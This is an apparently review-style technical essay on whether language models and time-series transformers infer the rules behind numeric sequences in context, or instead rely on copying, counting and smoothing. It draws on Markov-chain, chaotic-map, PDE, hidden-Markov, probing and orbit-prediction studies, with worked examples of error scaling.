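The argument goes back to Liu and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that LLaMA-2 13B recovers the transition rules of many systems from context alone. In one experiment they drew ten random transition matrices with four states each, generated a Markov chain from each, and gave the chains to the model as digits. They compared the model's probabilities for the next state, q, with the true ones, p, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

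D = −ln Σ √(p(x) q(x)).

The distance is 0 when the predicted and true probabilities agree. If the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, a prediction of 0.7 and 0.3 has a distance of 0.021, and a prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 has a distance of 0.005, so halving the error in the probabilities cuts the distance to about a quarter.

The distance fell roughly as a power of the context length. Memorization cannot explain this, since the matrices were random. With nine or more states, however, the distance no longer fell much, even for LLaMA-2 70B. A program that counts transitions would have kept improving, though more slowly than with fewer states.

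A second experiment used the logistic map with a small random disturbance ε added to each value before the rule f applies:

x(t+1) = f(x(t) + ε), with f(x) = 3.9x(1 − x).

The next value then approximately follows a bell curve with mean f(x) and standard deviation σ|f′(x)|, where σ is the standard deviation of the disturbance and f′(x) = 3.9(1 − 2x) is the slope of the map. If σ is 0.01, the standard deviation of the next value is about 0.031 when x is 0.9, but almost zero when x is 0.5, where the map is flat. A forecaster that learned only a typical amount of noise would miss this difference.

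LLaMA-2's predictions followed the true mean, and their spread rose and fell with x as the true spread did. However, Liu and colleagues measured the spread at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature divides the model's scores before softmax, so lower values give narrower predictions. They chose 0.7 because it matched the true spread best among values from 0.3 to 3, and they used the standard setting of 1 for the error curves. How the spread changes with x is good evidence about the model, but the overall width partly reflects the choice of temperature.

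The exceptions were Brownian motion, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, and geometric Brownian motion, a common model of stock prices in which the steps grow with the price. For both, the error stopped falling after about 100 values. Liu and colleagues point out that these series drift into new ranges of values, whereas the other systems keep returning to the same range. The model may therefore use only the recent part of the list.

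That explanation fits the data, but it fits poorly with the claim that the model learns rules. Brownian motion has about the simplest rule in the study, and every step in the list is equally informative about the size of the next one, whatever the level at which it occurred. A forecaster that had learned this would have kept improving past 100 values. LLaMA-2 had learned a good deal by then, including the bell shape of the next-value distribution, but it apparently did not combine the information from all the steps.

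Liu and colleagues also compared LLaMA-2 with simpler learners. On the Markov chains, its error curve resembled that of a bigram model, which counts transitions and so relies on in-context statistics. On the noisy logistic map, they trained a small neural network from scratch at each context length to predict the next value from the latest one. The network had the advantage of a built-in bell curve, but LLaMA-2 still did better when the context was long. However, the network was a general curve-fitter with no built-in parabola. None of the comparison methods started with the form of the equation, so the comparison cannot show whether LLaMA-2 behaved like a method that did.

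### Counting also follows a power law

Suppose a dry day has a 0.6 chance of leading to another dry day. Someone who estimates this chance by counting n dry days will typically be off by

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n),

which is 0.098 after 25 dry days, 0.049 after 100 and 0.024 after 400. Four times the data halves the error, so counting gives a power law with an exponent of ½. In Bhattacharyya distance, which behaves like the square of this error, the same forecaster has an exponent of 1. Exponents from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies measure error in the same way.

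In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) derived an upper limit on a language model's error when its prompt is a Markov chain. One part of the limit shrinks as N^(−1/2), but another part, which reflects the difference between text and Markov chains, does not shrink. They also tested several text-trained models on random three-state chains. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B stayed close to the N^(−1/2) rate, but the LLaMA-2 models, the family in which Liu and colleagues had found their scaling law, departed from it.

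With three states, Gemma was not clearly better than simple counting. With 700 states it was much better, but this doesn't show that it learned a deeper rule, because smoothing over nearby values or copying the size of earlier steps would also beat counting. The 700-state chain was a rounded Brownian motion, so neighbouring states had almost the same transitions, shifted by one. Simple counting treats the states as unrelated and has to see each one many times. Gemma's error also followed the predicted rate on this chain, so the plateau in LLaMA-2's error on Brownian motion may not occur in other models.

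Smoothing can also explain the changing spread on the noisy logistic map. In the context, the values that follow an x near 0.9 are widely scattered, while those that follow an x near 0.5 are close together. A forecaster that smooths over these following values reproduces the difference in spread without using f′(x).

### How copying alone produces a power law

Counting explains why accuracy grows with context for Markov chains, but not for chaotic series without noise. *Context parroting* explains the chaotic case with a parroting algorithm, which copies what followed the closest earlier match, and derives how fast the algorithm should improve as the context gets longer.

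1. Consider the latest point on an attractor and count the earlier points within a small distance ε of it. On a curve, doubling ε doubles the count. On a surface, it quadruples the count. In general the count is proportional to L × ε^d, where L is the context length and d is the attractor's correlation dimension. For a fractal attractor, d need not be a whole number.
2. The closest match lies roughly where this count reaches one. Setting L × ε^d equal to a constant gives ε ∝ L^(−1/d).
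3. One step later, the gap between the copied series and the true one is, on average, proportional to the original gap ε. The forecast error is therefore also proportional to L^(−1/d).

The table shows how much more context the algorithm needs.

| Dimension d | Context needed to halve the error | Context needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times |
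| 3 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 100,000 times |

Zhang and Gilpin measured the algorithm's exponent on their collection of chaotic systems and found a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with 1/d. This is strong evidence that copying improves faster on systems of lower dimension, but because Spearman correlation compares only rankings, it does not show that each exponent equals 1/d.

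Farmer and Sidorowich (1987), in *Predicting chaotic time series*, forecast chaotic data by approximating the dynamics locally, from earlier states close to the current one. They put the word "learn" in quotation marks when they described this method, and *Context parroting* notes that a similar scaling law exists for it. Averaging what followed close matches can also converge to the right answer without an equation. *On the convergence of the False Nearest Neighbours algorithm* (2026) gives conditions under which this average predicts correctly at almost every point of a long enough series.

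The derivation has two limits. First, the measurements were made on the parroting algorithm, and Zhang and Gilpin suggest only that the explanation might partly carry over to language models. Second, the derivation does not cover strongly random systems such as the four-state Markov chains, which they leave to future work. A longer record does not make copying more accurate on these systems, because copying one match still predicts a single outcome with certainty. The falling error on Markov chains is therefore evidence against copying from a single match, but not against counting.

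### Other reasons for improvement, and an exception

Bayesian updating also predicts steady improvement. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues derived a formula for a Bayesian learner that fit the curves of GPT-2 models about as accurately as existing scaling laws. When formulas based on different assumptions fit equally well, we can't use the fit to determine which assumptions are true.

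A longer context can also help a model identify which kind of process generated the data. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why do time series models need long context windows?* that this can matter even when the process has a short memory. Suppose each value depends only on the two before it, but the coefficients differ from series to series. A model that forecasts many such series needs more than two values to make the best possible forecast, because it must also work out the coefficients.

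Butera and colleagues tested the idea on two time-series foundation models, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL, using traffic, energy and climate data. The models received the latest 24 values plus an older stretch that ended two weeks earlier. On most datasets, lengthening the older stretch helped about as much as lengthening an unbroken context. They conclude that the models use part of the context to identify the process, which is a form of dynamical inference. But copying could produce the same result, because traffic data from two weeks ago also contains daily patterns that a model could copy.

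How quickly accuracy improves with context may depend more on the data than on the model. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) links the rate at which small transformers trained on text benefit from context to how quickly extra context reduces uncertainty about the text's next token. The attractor's dimension has a similar role in the derivation for copying.

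*Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) found that forecasts of hourly data from an electricity transformer got worse with very long contexts. The model's attention became more even, rising from 0.952 with 336 values to 0.989 with 3,000, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. The study suggests that old, irrelevant readings drowned out the recent ones.

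### Forecasting a differential equation

Bao and colleagues tested text-trained models on a harder kind of data, solutions of partial differential equations. These equations describe quantities that vary in both space and time, such as the temperature along a rod. The main test used the Allen–Cahn equation, a model of how the metals in an alloy separate:

∂u/∂t = 0.001 ∂²u/∂x² − 2(u³ − u).

The first term on the right smooths out differences between neighbouring points, and the second pushes the value at each point towards −1 or +1. The researchers started from random initial profiles and recorded u at 14 points in space. They wrote each time slice (the 14 values at one moment) as a row of numbers, with commas between values and semicolons between slices. The models received no equation or instructions.

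Three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, predicted the final slice from all the earlier ones. As the number of time steps N rose from 2 to 40, their error fell approximately as 1/N. The error of standard numerical solvers, which use the equation itself, fell at about the same rate. With at least ten steps, the 8-billion-parameter model was about as accurate as the solvers. Other equations and two models from other developers gave similar trends.

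The models stopped resembling a solver on finer spatial grids. With 50 time steps, their error grew roughly in proportion to the number of points in space, whereas a stable solver does not normally get worse on a finer grid. When the models predicted ten slices in a row from their own output, their error grew as a power of the number of steps. The largest model still followed the solution closely, but the smallest drifted.

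Bao and colleagues also measured the entropy of the models' predictions, which is high when probability is spread over many values and low when it is concentrated on a few. They describe three stages:

- With two slices of context, the models put commas in the right places, but the numbers had little to do with the equation.
- With three to nine, entropy peaked while accuracy improved quickly.
- From about ten, entropy fell and accuracy improved more slowly.

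They interpret this as the model first imitating the format, then exploring, and finally making confident predictions based on the dynamics. But confidence is a poor guide to understanding here, because in the ten-step forecasts, entropy fell from one step to the next while the error grew.

### Smaller steps make an easier test

The 1/N result has a confound. The total time span was always 0.5, so doubling the number of steps halved the time between slices. A forecaster that just repeats the last slice is off by about the rate of change times the step size, so its error also falls as 1/N without any learning. The drop in entropy has the same confound, because the next slice is easier to guess when it is closer to the last one.

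In an appendix, Bao and colleagues test whether the models are just repeating the last slice. They show that neighbouring slices differ even with the smallest steps, and they compare the models' error with the error from repeating the last slice. With enough context, the 8- and 3-billion-parameter models had about a tenth of the error of repetition. The 1-billion-parameter model also beat repetition on the main grid but ended up worse on fine spatial grids.

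This shows that the two larger models were not just repeating the last slice. It also rules out copying by finding the earlier slice most like the last one and repeating what followed it. The solution changes steadily, so the closest match is usually the second-to-last slice, and copying what followed it gives the last slice again.

But the slope of the curve still doesn't show whether the rule was learned, and the one-step test leaves out another simple method, which is to add the latest change to the latest value. This is the simplest form of step-copying and requires no equation. The table uses both methods to predict the value at t = 0.5 of a single quantity that grows as u = t². This calculation is not part of the study.

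| Time steps | Step size | Error from repeating the last value | Error from adding the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0050 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.0244 | 0.0013 |
| 40 | 0.0125 | 0.0123 | 0.0003 |

With 10 steps, adding the latest change to the last value is about ten times as accurate as repeating the last value. Rounding to three digits would keep the last column from falling so far, and the Allen–Cahn solution is more complicated than t². Still, a method that only continues the local trend could be ten times as accurate as repetition.

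The longer forecasts are a tougher test. Given 31 slices, the Llama models predicted the next 15 with much lower error than either repetition or a linear model that Bao and colleagues fitted to the same context. This makes the simplest explanations less likely. But the linear model was a fairly weak baseline, because it had to estimate at least 14 coefficients for each point in space from only 30 transitions between similar slices. A linear model that used the same few coefficients at every point, as the real equation does, would have been a better comparison.

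The same question applies to the conservation of heat. In a perfectly insulated rod, heat moves but the total stays constant. The 8-billion-parameter model kept the total closer to its true value than solvers on the same coarse grid did, which Bao and colleagues take as a sign that in-context learning can capture conservation laws. But repeating the last slice would also keep the total constant, and so would adding the latest change at every point, because the changes along an insulated rod sum to zero. The result would be more convincing for a quantity that these shortcuts don't conserve.

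### What a scaling curve can distinguish

Language models do extract more information from longer contexts in many of these tests, and on Markov chains and the noisy logistic map they must be pooling many observations. On the Markov chains, the transition table is the rule, so the models do learn the rule in a modest sense. But accuracy that grows with context does not show that a model has found an equation, because many methods that do not find one also improve with more context.

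For the logistic map without noise, the second premise is doubtful even for a forecaster that learns the rule. The rescaled map is still a parabola, with three unknown coefficients. A forecaster that assumed a parabola could estimate them from a few transitions, and its error would drop almost at once to the limit set by rounding. LLaMA-2's error fell gradually. That looks more like copying or smoothing, although a forecaster that started with many possible rules and slowly gave more weight to the parabola could also improve gradually.

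The table compares how each method's one-step error should shrink as the number of context values, L, grows large. For the Markov chain, the error is in the predicted probabilities.

| Method | Chaotic series without noise | Markov chain with few states |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | No improvement | No improvement |
| Copy the closest match | L^(−1/d) | No improvement |
| Fit a line through close matches | L^(−2/d) | Does not apply |
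| Estimate the coefficients of a known type of rule | Rapid drop to the rounding limit | L^(−1/2), by counting |

The exponent for fitted lines is twice as large because a line accounts for the local slope, which leaves an error proportional to the square of the distance to the matches. Measuring a language model's exponent on several noise-free systems of known dimension could therefore help distinguish some of the methods, provided the time between values stays fixed and the errors stay well above the rounding limit.

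Even then, the curve would describe accuracy only on states like those already in the context. A researcher could test other states by ending the list with a chosen value and recording the model's prediction, then repeating this for many values to trace the whole rule. Liu and colleagues considered this for LLaMA-2 but decided against it because the added value would break the rule that the rest of the list follows.

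## Evidence that models recover hidden states and laws of motion

Accuracy on a long list doesn't show that a model has found the rule, so several research groups have looked for dynamical inference more directly. Some search a model's activations for quantities that aren't given in the input, such as a hidden state or a physical energy. Others test models on systems unlike those in the training data.

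### Four degrees of dynamical inference

A forecaster can know more or less about the process behind a series. Suppose an instrument records the height of a weight bobbing on a frictionless spring, measured from its resting point:

0, 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0, 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0

| Degree | What the forecaster works out | What it can then predict |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating transitions | After 0 comes 4 half the time and −4 half the time | The odds of each next value, for values already seen |
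| Reconstructing a hidden state | The value before the last 0 was −4, so the weight is moving up | The next value is 4 |
| Estimating parameters | Next value = c × latest value − the one before, with c = 1 | Swings of any size: 0, 10 leads to 10, 0, −10 |
| Holding a general law | How c depends on the mass and the spring's stiffness | Motion under new conditions: four times the mass doubles the period, from 6 steps to 12 |

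Reaching the second degree doesn't require an equation. Context parroting with D = 2 also predicts the next value correctly, because the pair −4, 0 occurred earlier and was followed by 4. Copying and counting can therefore handle any hidden state that a short run of recent values reveals. They fail at the third degree because the list contains no 10. The fourth degree requires information that isn't in the list, so that information has to come from training or from records made under other conditions.

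### What a transfer operator describes

Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) found evidence for the first two degrees in small transformers. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, they argue that these networks estimate a transfer operator from the list. A transfer operator describes how a distribution of states changes over time. If 100 copies of a system start at different points, the operator maps their current distribution to their distribution one step later. Researchers usually approximate it with a transition matrix, which they build by dividing the possible states into cells and counting moves from each cell to each other cell.

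The operator's eigenvalues measure how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. Suppose an attractor has a left and a right half, and 5% of the copies in each half cross over at every step. If 100 copies all start on the left, the split is 95 to 5 after one step and 90.5 to 9.5 after two. The gap between the halves shrinks from 100 to 90 to 81, a factor of 0.9 each time, so 0.9 is an eigenvalue. An even split never changes, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1. Other eigenvalues close to 1 correspond to patterns that fade slowly, usually because the system stays in some regions for a long time.

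### Training on one system and testing on another

Bao, Lai and Gilpin trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained each transformer on one variable of one system of differential equations, with the values sorted into 100 bins, and then had it forecast a different system from a context of up to 512 values. They repeated this for 100 pairs of systems, and for 500 pairs in some measurements.

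The transformers forecast the unfamiliar systems better than simple baselines such as predicting the mean. Their forecasts were most accurate when the unfamiliar system was statistically similar to the training system. Across 500 pairs of systems, the error had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the two systems differed. The forecasts therefore still depended partly on a prior learned from the training system.

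On new runs of the system the network was trained on, its error fell, rose as it overfitted, and eventually fell again, a pattern called double descent. Its error on unfamiliar systems also went through double descent, but earlier in training. The researchers conclude that the network learns a strategy that carries over to other systems, but that what it learns about its training system limits how well the strategy works.

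The researchers measured how much history the transformers used by testing them on Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with an adjustable number of variables. They varied this number from 3 to 25 but always showed the transformer only one variable. They then found how many past values a Markov chain needed to best imitate the transformer's predictions. This number rose in proportion to the attractor's dimension, as expected from delay embedding theory.

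The researchers tabulated the transformer's predictions after each short run of values to get a transition matrix over delay vectors. The matrix's largest eigenvalues closely matched those of the real system with all its variables visible.

Bao, Lai and Gilpin (who also co-wrote *Context parroting*) say that this strategy goes beyond parroting. Parroting relies on a single match, whereas an estimated transfer operator combines transitions from the whole context and includes the regions where the system stays for long periods.

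But this is still counting, since estimating the operator "corresponds to bigram counting on delay coordinates", according to the paper's appendix. The error in the transformer's long-run distribution also fell with context length at the rate expected from a program that counts transitions. The match in eigenvalues can't distinguish counting from anything deeper, because the researchers also obtained the true operator by counting.

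The growing memory is more interesting, since a counter with a fixed window would not adapt this way. However, the transformer may not have estimated the dimension. The circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues found gives some weight to partial matches, and it might also appear to use more history on series where longer matches predict better.

Attention does not always achieve even delay embedding. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, trained single-layer transformers on individual systems. With some variables hidden, attention combined past values into a substitute for the missing state, provided the context was long enough and the network had enough internal dimensions. But one attention head with no further processing blurred some simple oscillations. Softmax weights are never negative, so the head can only average past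 values, while predicting oscillations often requires subtracting one. In the spring example, 4, 4 is followed by 0, but any average of 4 and 4 is 4.

### Predicting hidden Markov models

In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state moves as a Markov chain and produces a visible symbol at each step. Suppose a machine is either good or worn and stays in its current condition with probability 0.9 from one part to the next. It makes faulty parts 10% of the time when good and 50% when worn, and both conditions are equally likely at the start. After two faulty parts followed by a sound one, the next part has a 38% chance of being faulty. After three sound parts, the chance is 20%. The latest part is sound in both cases, so a forecaster that looks only at that part must give the same probability for both.

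In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested text-trained Qwen and Llama models on 234 hidden Markov processes with 2 to 64 hidden states. They generated 4,096 sequences for each process and gave the models contexts of 4 to 2,048 symbols. As the context grew, the models' accuracy approached that of the Viterbi algorithm, which used the true probabilities of each process to infer the most likely hidden states. The models approached this optimum slowly or not at all when the process was very random or the hidden state had a long memory.

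In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B did better than programs that count what followed the last one, two or three symbols. It also did better than the Baum–Welch algorithm, the standard method for this task, which estimates the hidden process's probabilities.

Exact counting therefore doesn't explain the results, but a model can reach near-optimal accuracy without tracking the hidden state over a long period. Dai and colleagues also tested a predictor that had the true probabilities but used only the last few symbols. It came close to the optimum when the hidden state's dependence on its past faded quickly, and the language models did well in the same cases.

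The group's 2026 follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, examined the internal activations of Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers computed the running estimates that several algorithms would make from each sequence. They trained probes to find these estimates in the model's activations, then used activation patching to replace them with estimates from a different sequence. They did this for one process in which the latest symbol nearly reveals the hidden state, and another in which the symbols are noisy and the state changes slowly, so a good forecaster has to combine many symbols.

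On the noisy process, a probe could easily read the estimate based on the latest symbol alone, but replacing that estimate had almost no effect on the output. Replacing the estimate of a "soft n-gram" changed the output much more. A soft n-gram gives each of the last four symbols a weight learned from the context and adds up the results. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the answer from a short window, even when a longer memory would improve the approximation.

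So these models go beyond a plain transition table by using earlier symbols to compensate for the hidden state. But the method that best explains their predictions is closer to smoothed counting than to inferring the hidden process.

### Energy inside a language model

A feature that tracks energy would suggest that a model does more than copy, because energy is a property of the physical system and never appears in the list of numbers. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, looked for such features in Qwen3-14B, a text-trained model. They simulated three masses on a line, joined by two springs. The prompt named the system and listed 32 to 512 past positions of all three masses. For each of the next 32 steps, the researchers supplied the true positions of the first two masses, and the model predicted the position of the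 third.

Forecasts improved with a longer history. The researchers then compared the model's activations with kinetic energy, potential energy and the difference between them. The correlations were highest in the middle layers, rose as the history got longer, and were higher in 20 successful forecasts than in 20 failed ones. The researchers found the same trend when they repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of them active at once.

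They also estimated how much a small change in each activation would affect the probability of the digits the model wrote. In successful forecasts, the activations that tracked energy tended to have more influence, again mainly in the middle layers. Activations that tracked the third mass's position or velocity did not show this pattern. This suggests that the model uses the energy-related activations, but the researchers only estimated their influence and did not replace them to see whether the forecast changed.

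Energy is hard to separate from simpler properties of the numbers. A spring's energy grows with the square of its amplitude, so an activation that tracks how widely the numbers vary would correlate with energy too. Total energy is also constant within each run, so 20 runs supply only 20 different values. Each layer has 5,120 activations, and some are likely to correlate with those 20 values by chance. Song and colleagues found much lower correlations with random numbers of a similar size, but that comparison addresses the problem only if each random number also stayed fixed throughout a run.

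A forecaster could also predict the third position without modeling springs or energy. The masses act only on one another, so their total momentum never changes, and the third position always equals a fixed weighted sum of the other two plus a term that changes at a constant rate. The forecaster could estimate the weights from the list by linear regression, then calculate the third position from the two true positions it receives. Copying might also work on a long list, because the oscillations nearly repeat. Accurate forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the model inferred how the masses move.

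### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

A network may encode a system's energy accurately without using it to make predictions. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current position and velocity. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from the network's activations with an R-squared of 1.00. Liao and Cao then replaced the part of the activations that encodes energy with the same part from another state. If the network used energy, its prediction should have changed along with the energy, but the correlation between the two changes was −0.01.

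The result makes sense because position and velocity already determine the next state, so energy adds no information. The same thing happened with a simulated electrical circuit, a wave equation and Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter model pretrained on fluid simulations. In Poseidon-B, a probe read conserved quantities from a middle layer with an R-squared of 0.92, but swapping them gave a correlation of only 0.06.

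Liao and Cao then trained a new output on the pendulum network's unchanged activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing. The same swap now gave a correlation of 0.97. This is not very surprising, because the farthest point of a swing depends only on energy, so the new output had to get energy from the activations. The swap can also miss ways the original network uses energy, because it changes only one direction in the activations and the network may store the same information in others.

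Text-trained models can have the same gap. In Dai and colleagues' follow-up, a probe could read the best possible estimate of the hidden state from OLMo-2-1B, even though the model predicted these sequences poorly. Patching in activations from another sequence did not move its predictions towards those the new estimate implied.

Correlations with physical quantities can also be too common to be strong evidence. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to extract 22,528 features from one layer of Walrus, a fluid-simulation model with 1.3 billion parameters. They compared each feature with enstrophy, a measure of the total swirling in a flow. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85, far above the threshold of 0.30 they obtained by shuffling the enstrophy values, but about 10% of the features passed that threshold. Some features played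 similar roles in different simulations, but only intermittently, and their patterns could change completely from one time step to the next.

Shuffling probably made the threshold too easy to pass. Enstrophy changes gradually during a simulation, so any feature that also changes gradually will tend to correlate with it more strongly than a shuffled series, which jumps around.

### Does the forecast change when a parameter changes?

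A direct test of the third degree, estimating parameters, is to change one parameter of the process and check whether the forecast changes as it should. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran this test on nine time-series foundation models in *Dynamical Parameters*. They generated pairs of 256-value histories that had the same random noise but differed in one parameter, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation, and compared the 16-step forecasts for each pair.

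Each model received two scores. The first measures how well a linear probe can read the parameter from the model's activations. The second, the response, measures how far the forecast moves in the right direction when the parameter changes. For both, a score of 1 matches a reference forecaster that knows the type of process. A negative response means the forecast moved the wrong way. The table gives the scores of four models for the slope of a linear trend.

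| Model | Slope readable from activations | Response of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |

A probe can read the slope almost perfectly from Time-MoE and Timer-XL, yet their forecasts move in the wrong direction. The probe's accuracy is unremarkable, because a linear formula can recover the slope from the raw history just as well. The slope is hard to read from TimesFM 3, even with a more flexible probe, but that model's forecasts respond almost exactly as they should. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the information.

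Across the 63 combinations of nine models and seven single-parameter processes, the median response was only 0.46, although readability exceeded 0.95 in 42 of them. On the frequency of an oscillation, which a forecaster would need to extend the spring's motion to new swings, the best model reached 0.64. The later layers could produce the correct response in every combination when the researchers edited the activations directly, but changing the parameter in the input moved the activations in a different direction from those edits.

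### Fitting the rule inside the network

In *Test-Time Forecasting*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) built networks that do estimate parameters. These networks have recurrent depth, meaning they run the context through the same layer many times. For a simplified form of attention without softmax, the researchers prove that each pass can perform one step of gradient descent towards the matrix that best maps each state in the context to the next. More passes then give a better fit.

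A related design fits a small forecasting model to the context directly. Lai and colleagues tested a 17-parameter version on an equation for how a substance spreads out while a current carries it along. The Péclet number measures how strong the current's effect is relative to the spreading. The researchers trained the network on Péclet numbers in the lower half of a range from a thousand to a hundred million (on a logarithmic scale), then tested it on the upper half. They could calculate the Péclet number from the weights that the network fitted to each new context, and the result approached the true value as the number of passes increased.

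Copying and counting can't explain this result, because neither produces an estimate of the Péclet number. But the researchers built the fitting procedure into the network and gave it a form that suits the equation, so the experiment shows that a network can infer parameters from context, not that ordinary language models do. The approach also has limits on harder problems, such as a one-dimensional model of turbulence. More passes improved forecasts for domains larger and more chaotic than those in training, but the network put too much energy into small-scale motion.

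### Orbits without gravity

Newton's law of gravity is an example of the fourth degree. The force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them, and this holds for any planet. Johannes Kepler had earlier described the orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will go next but doesn't give the force on it.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on a planet. If it had learned Newton's law, those few examples should have been enough for it to predict other forces well, but its predictions were poor. The researchers searched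 for a formula that fitted these predictions and found a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data. They conclude that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

The test is demanding, because a network might encode force in a way that a little extra training doesn't reveal. But Vafa and colleagues have good reason to use it, since a general law is useful in practice because it makes new questions easier to answer, and this network had no such advantage.

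The failure may have come from how Vafa and colleagues trained the network rather than from transformers in general. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues split each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The network had to learn which bins were neighbours, but learned this only roughly. A linear probe could read a bin's position from its embedding with an R-squared of 0.86, and errors in position cause errors in distance and therefore in force.

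Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained their own transformer on continuous coordinates and added noise to the training contexts so that small errors would not build up. With a long context, it learned to fit an ellipse to all the earlier points and continue the curve, as Kepler did. When they restricted its attention to the most recent positions, representations of gravitational force appeared in the network instead. Two successive positions are enough to apply Newton's laws over a short time step, but usually too few to determine an ellipse without those laws.

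A long context therefore let the network predict orbits without learning the law. A language model given a long list of numbers may likewise predict the next ones without learning the rule behind them. The evidence that the short-context network learned Newton's law is, as usual, incomplete, because its activations may represent force even if its predictions don't depend on it. A swap like Liao and Cao's could test whether they do.

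## When the model reasons in writing or runs code first

Most of the experiments so far read the next number directly from a model, usually a small open one. In late 2026, a leading model asked for a forecast tends to write out some reasoning first, and it may fit an equation in code before it answers. A model that reasons in writing can find a pattern in one step and refer back to it when applying it in another. If it runs code, an ordinary program calculates the number. Copying, priors and dynamical inference can all still contribute, but at different stages.

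### One series handled in three ways

Suppose a shop reports its sales three times a year, and the figures for two years are

12, 20, 16, 18, 30, 24.

Every figure in the second year is 1.5 times the one a year earlier, which suggests that the next will be 27.

A model that continues the list immediately could answer 18 by repeating the second year. It could answer 27 by copying a ratio, since 24 is 0.8 times 30, just as 16 was 0.8 times 20, and the figure after 16 was 1.125 times as large, which gives 27 when applied to 24. But it could also get 27 by estimating the yearly growth, perhaps with help from a prior about sales, so that answer alone doesn't show which method the model used.

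A model that reasons in writing might note that each value is 1.5 times the one three places back, so the next value is 18 × 1.5 = 27. Recognising this kind of pattern may depend on a prior from training, while finding the 1.5 means estimating a parameter from the list. Once 27 is in the text, the model can copy it as its final answer.

A model that writes code can fit several candidates and compare them.

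| Candidate | Largest error on past values | Forecast of 7th value | Forecast of 13th value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous year | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Straight line | 6.1 | 29.2 | 45.0 |
| Each season rises by its own fixed amount a year | 0 | 24 | 36 |
| All seasons grow by the same factor a year | 0 | 27 | 60.8 |

Two candidates fit perfectly. The one with fixed amounts would fit any six values, because it has six parameters (a starting level and a rise for each season). The one with a growth factor has only four, so its perfect fit is better evidence. A program that penalises extra parameters would choose it.

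But the program can only compare the candidates it receives, and these depend heavily on the model's prior. Copying can be one of them, as in the first row. The model must also decide how far to trust the candidate that fits best. Two years of data can't show that sales will keep growing by half every year, and the two perfect fits are about 25 apart by the 13th value.

### Does written reasoning improve forecasts?

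*Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) describes what models write when they reason about a forecast. They look for trends and seasonal patterns, weigh methods such as repeating the last season or extending the trend, and then criticise their own reasoning. Whether this improves the forecast depends on the model and the data.

*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares direct answers with written reasoning in text-trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models were tested on Context-is-Key, a benchmark of 71 tasks in which text supplies information missing from the past values. Written reasoning lowered the error score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.267 to 0.220 and that of Gemma-3-4B from 0.784 to 0.593. The time-series models TimesFM and Chronos, which saw only the numbers, scored 0.254 and 0.274. Qwen2.5-7B was the only one of the four language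 models to beat both, but it could also read the text, so its lower error doesn't prove that it extrapolates better.

On a second benchmark, some of the language models' errors were several orders of magnitude larger than those of the time-series models. These errors came mainly from using the wrong scale or unit, such as reading a percentage as a count, rather than from getting the trend wrong. In these cases, the model's prior about the quantity overrode numbers in the prompt.

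*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) compared three reasoning models with older models from the same developers. GPT-5 forecast better than GPT-4o, but Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did significantly worse than Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not have caused these differences in performance.

Switching reasoning on and off is a cleaner comparison. In *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026), a model without reasoning extended a straight line past a point where the series changed direction, but it found the change with reasoning. On another series, reasoning made all the sampled forecasts follow a single periodic template, whereas without it each sample repeated a different fixed pattern. The spread of samples could therefore understate uncertainty when the written reasoning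 has already fixed the pattern.

### Joining a language model to a time-series model

Some systems use a time-series model to forecast the numbers and a language model to interpret text. TimeOmni-o1 (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the time-series model Chronos-2 with the language model Qwen3.5-9B. The language model reasons about the series and a described event, such as a heatwave, and ends with an instruction about the direction, shape and relative size of the event's effect. Chronos-2 then makes the forecast, using the language model's internal activations as an extra input.

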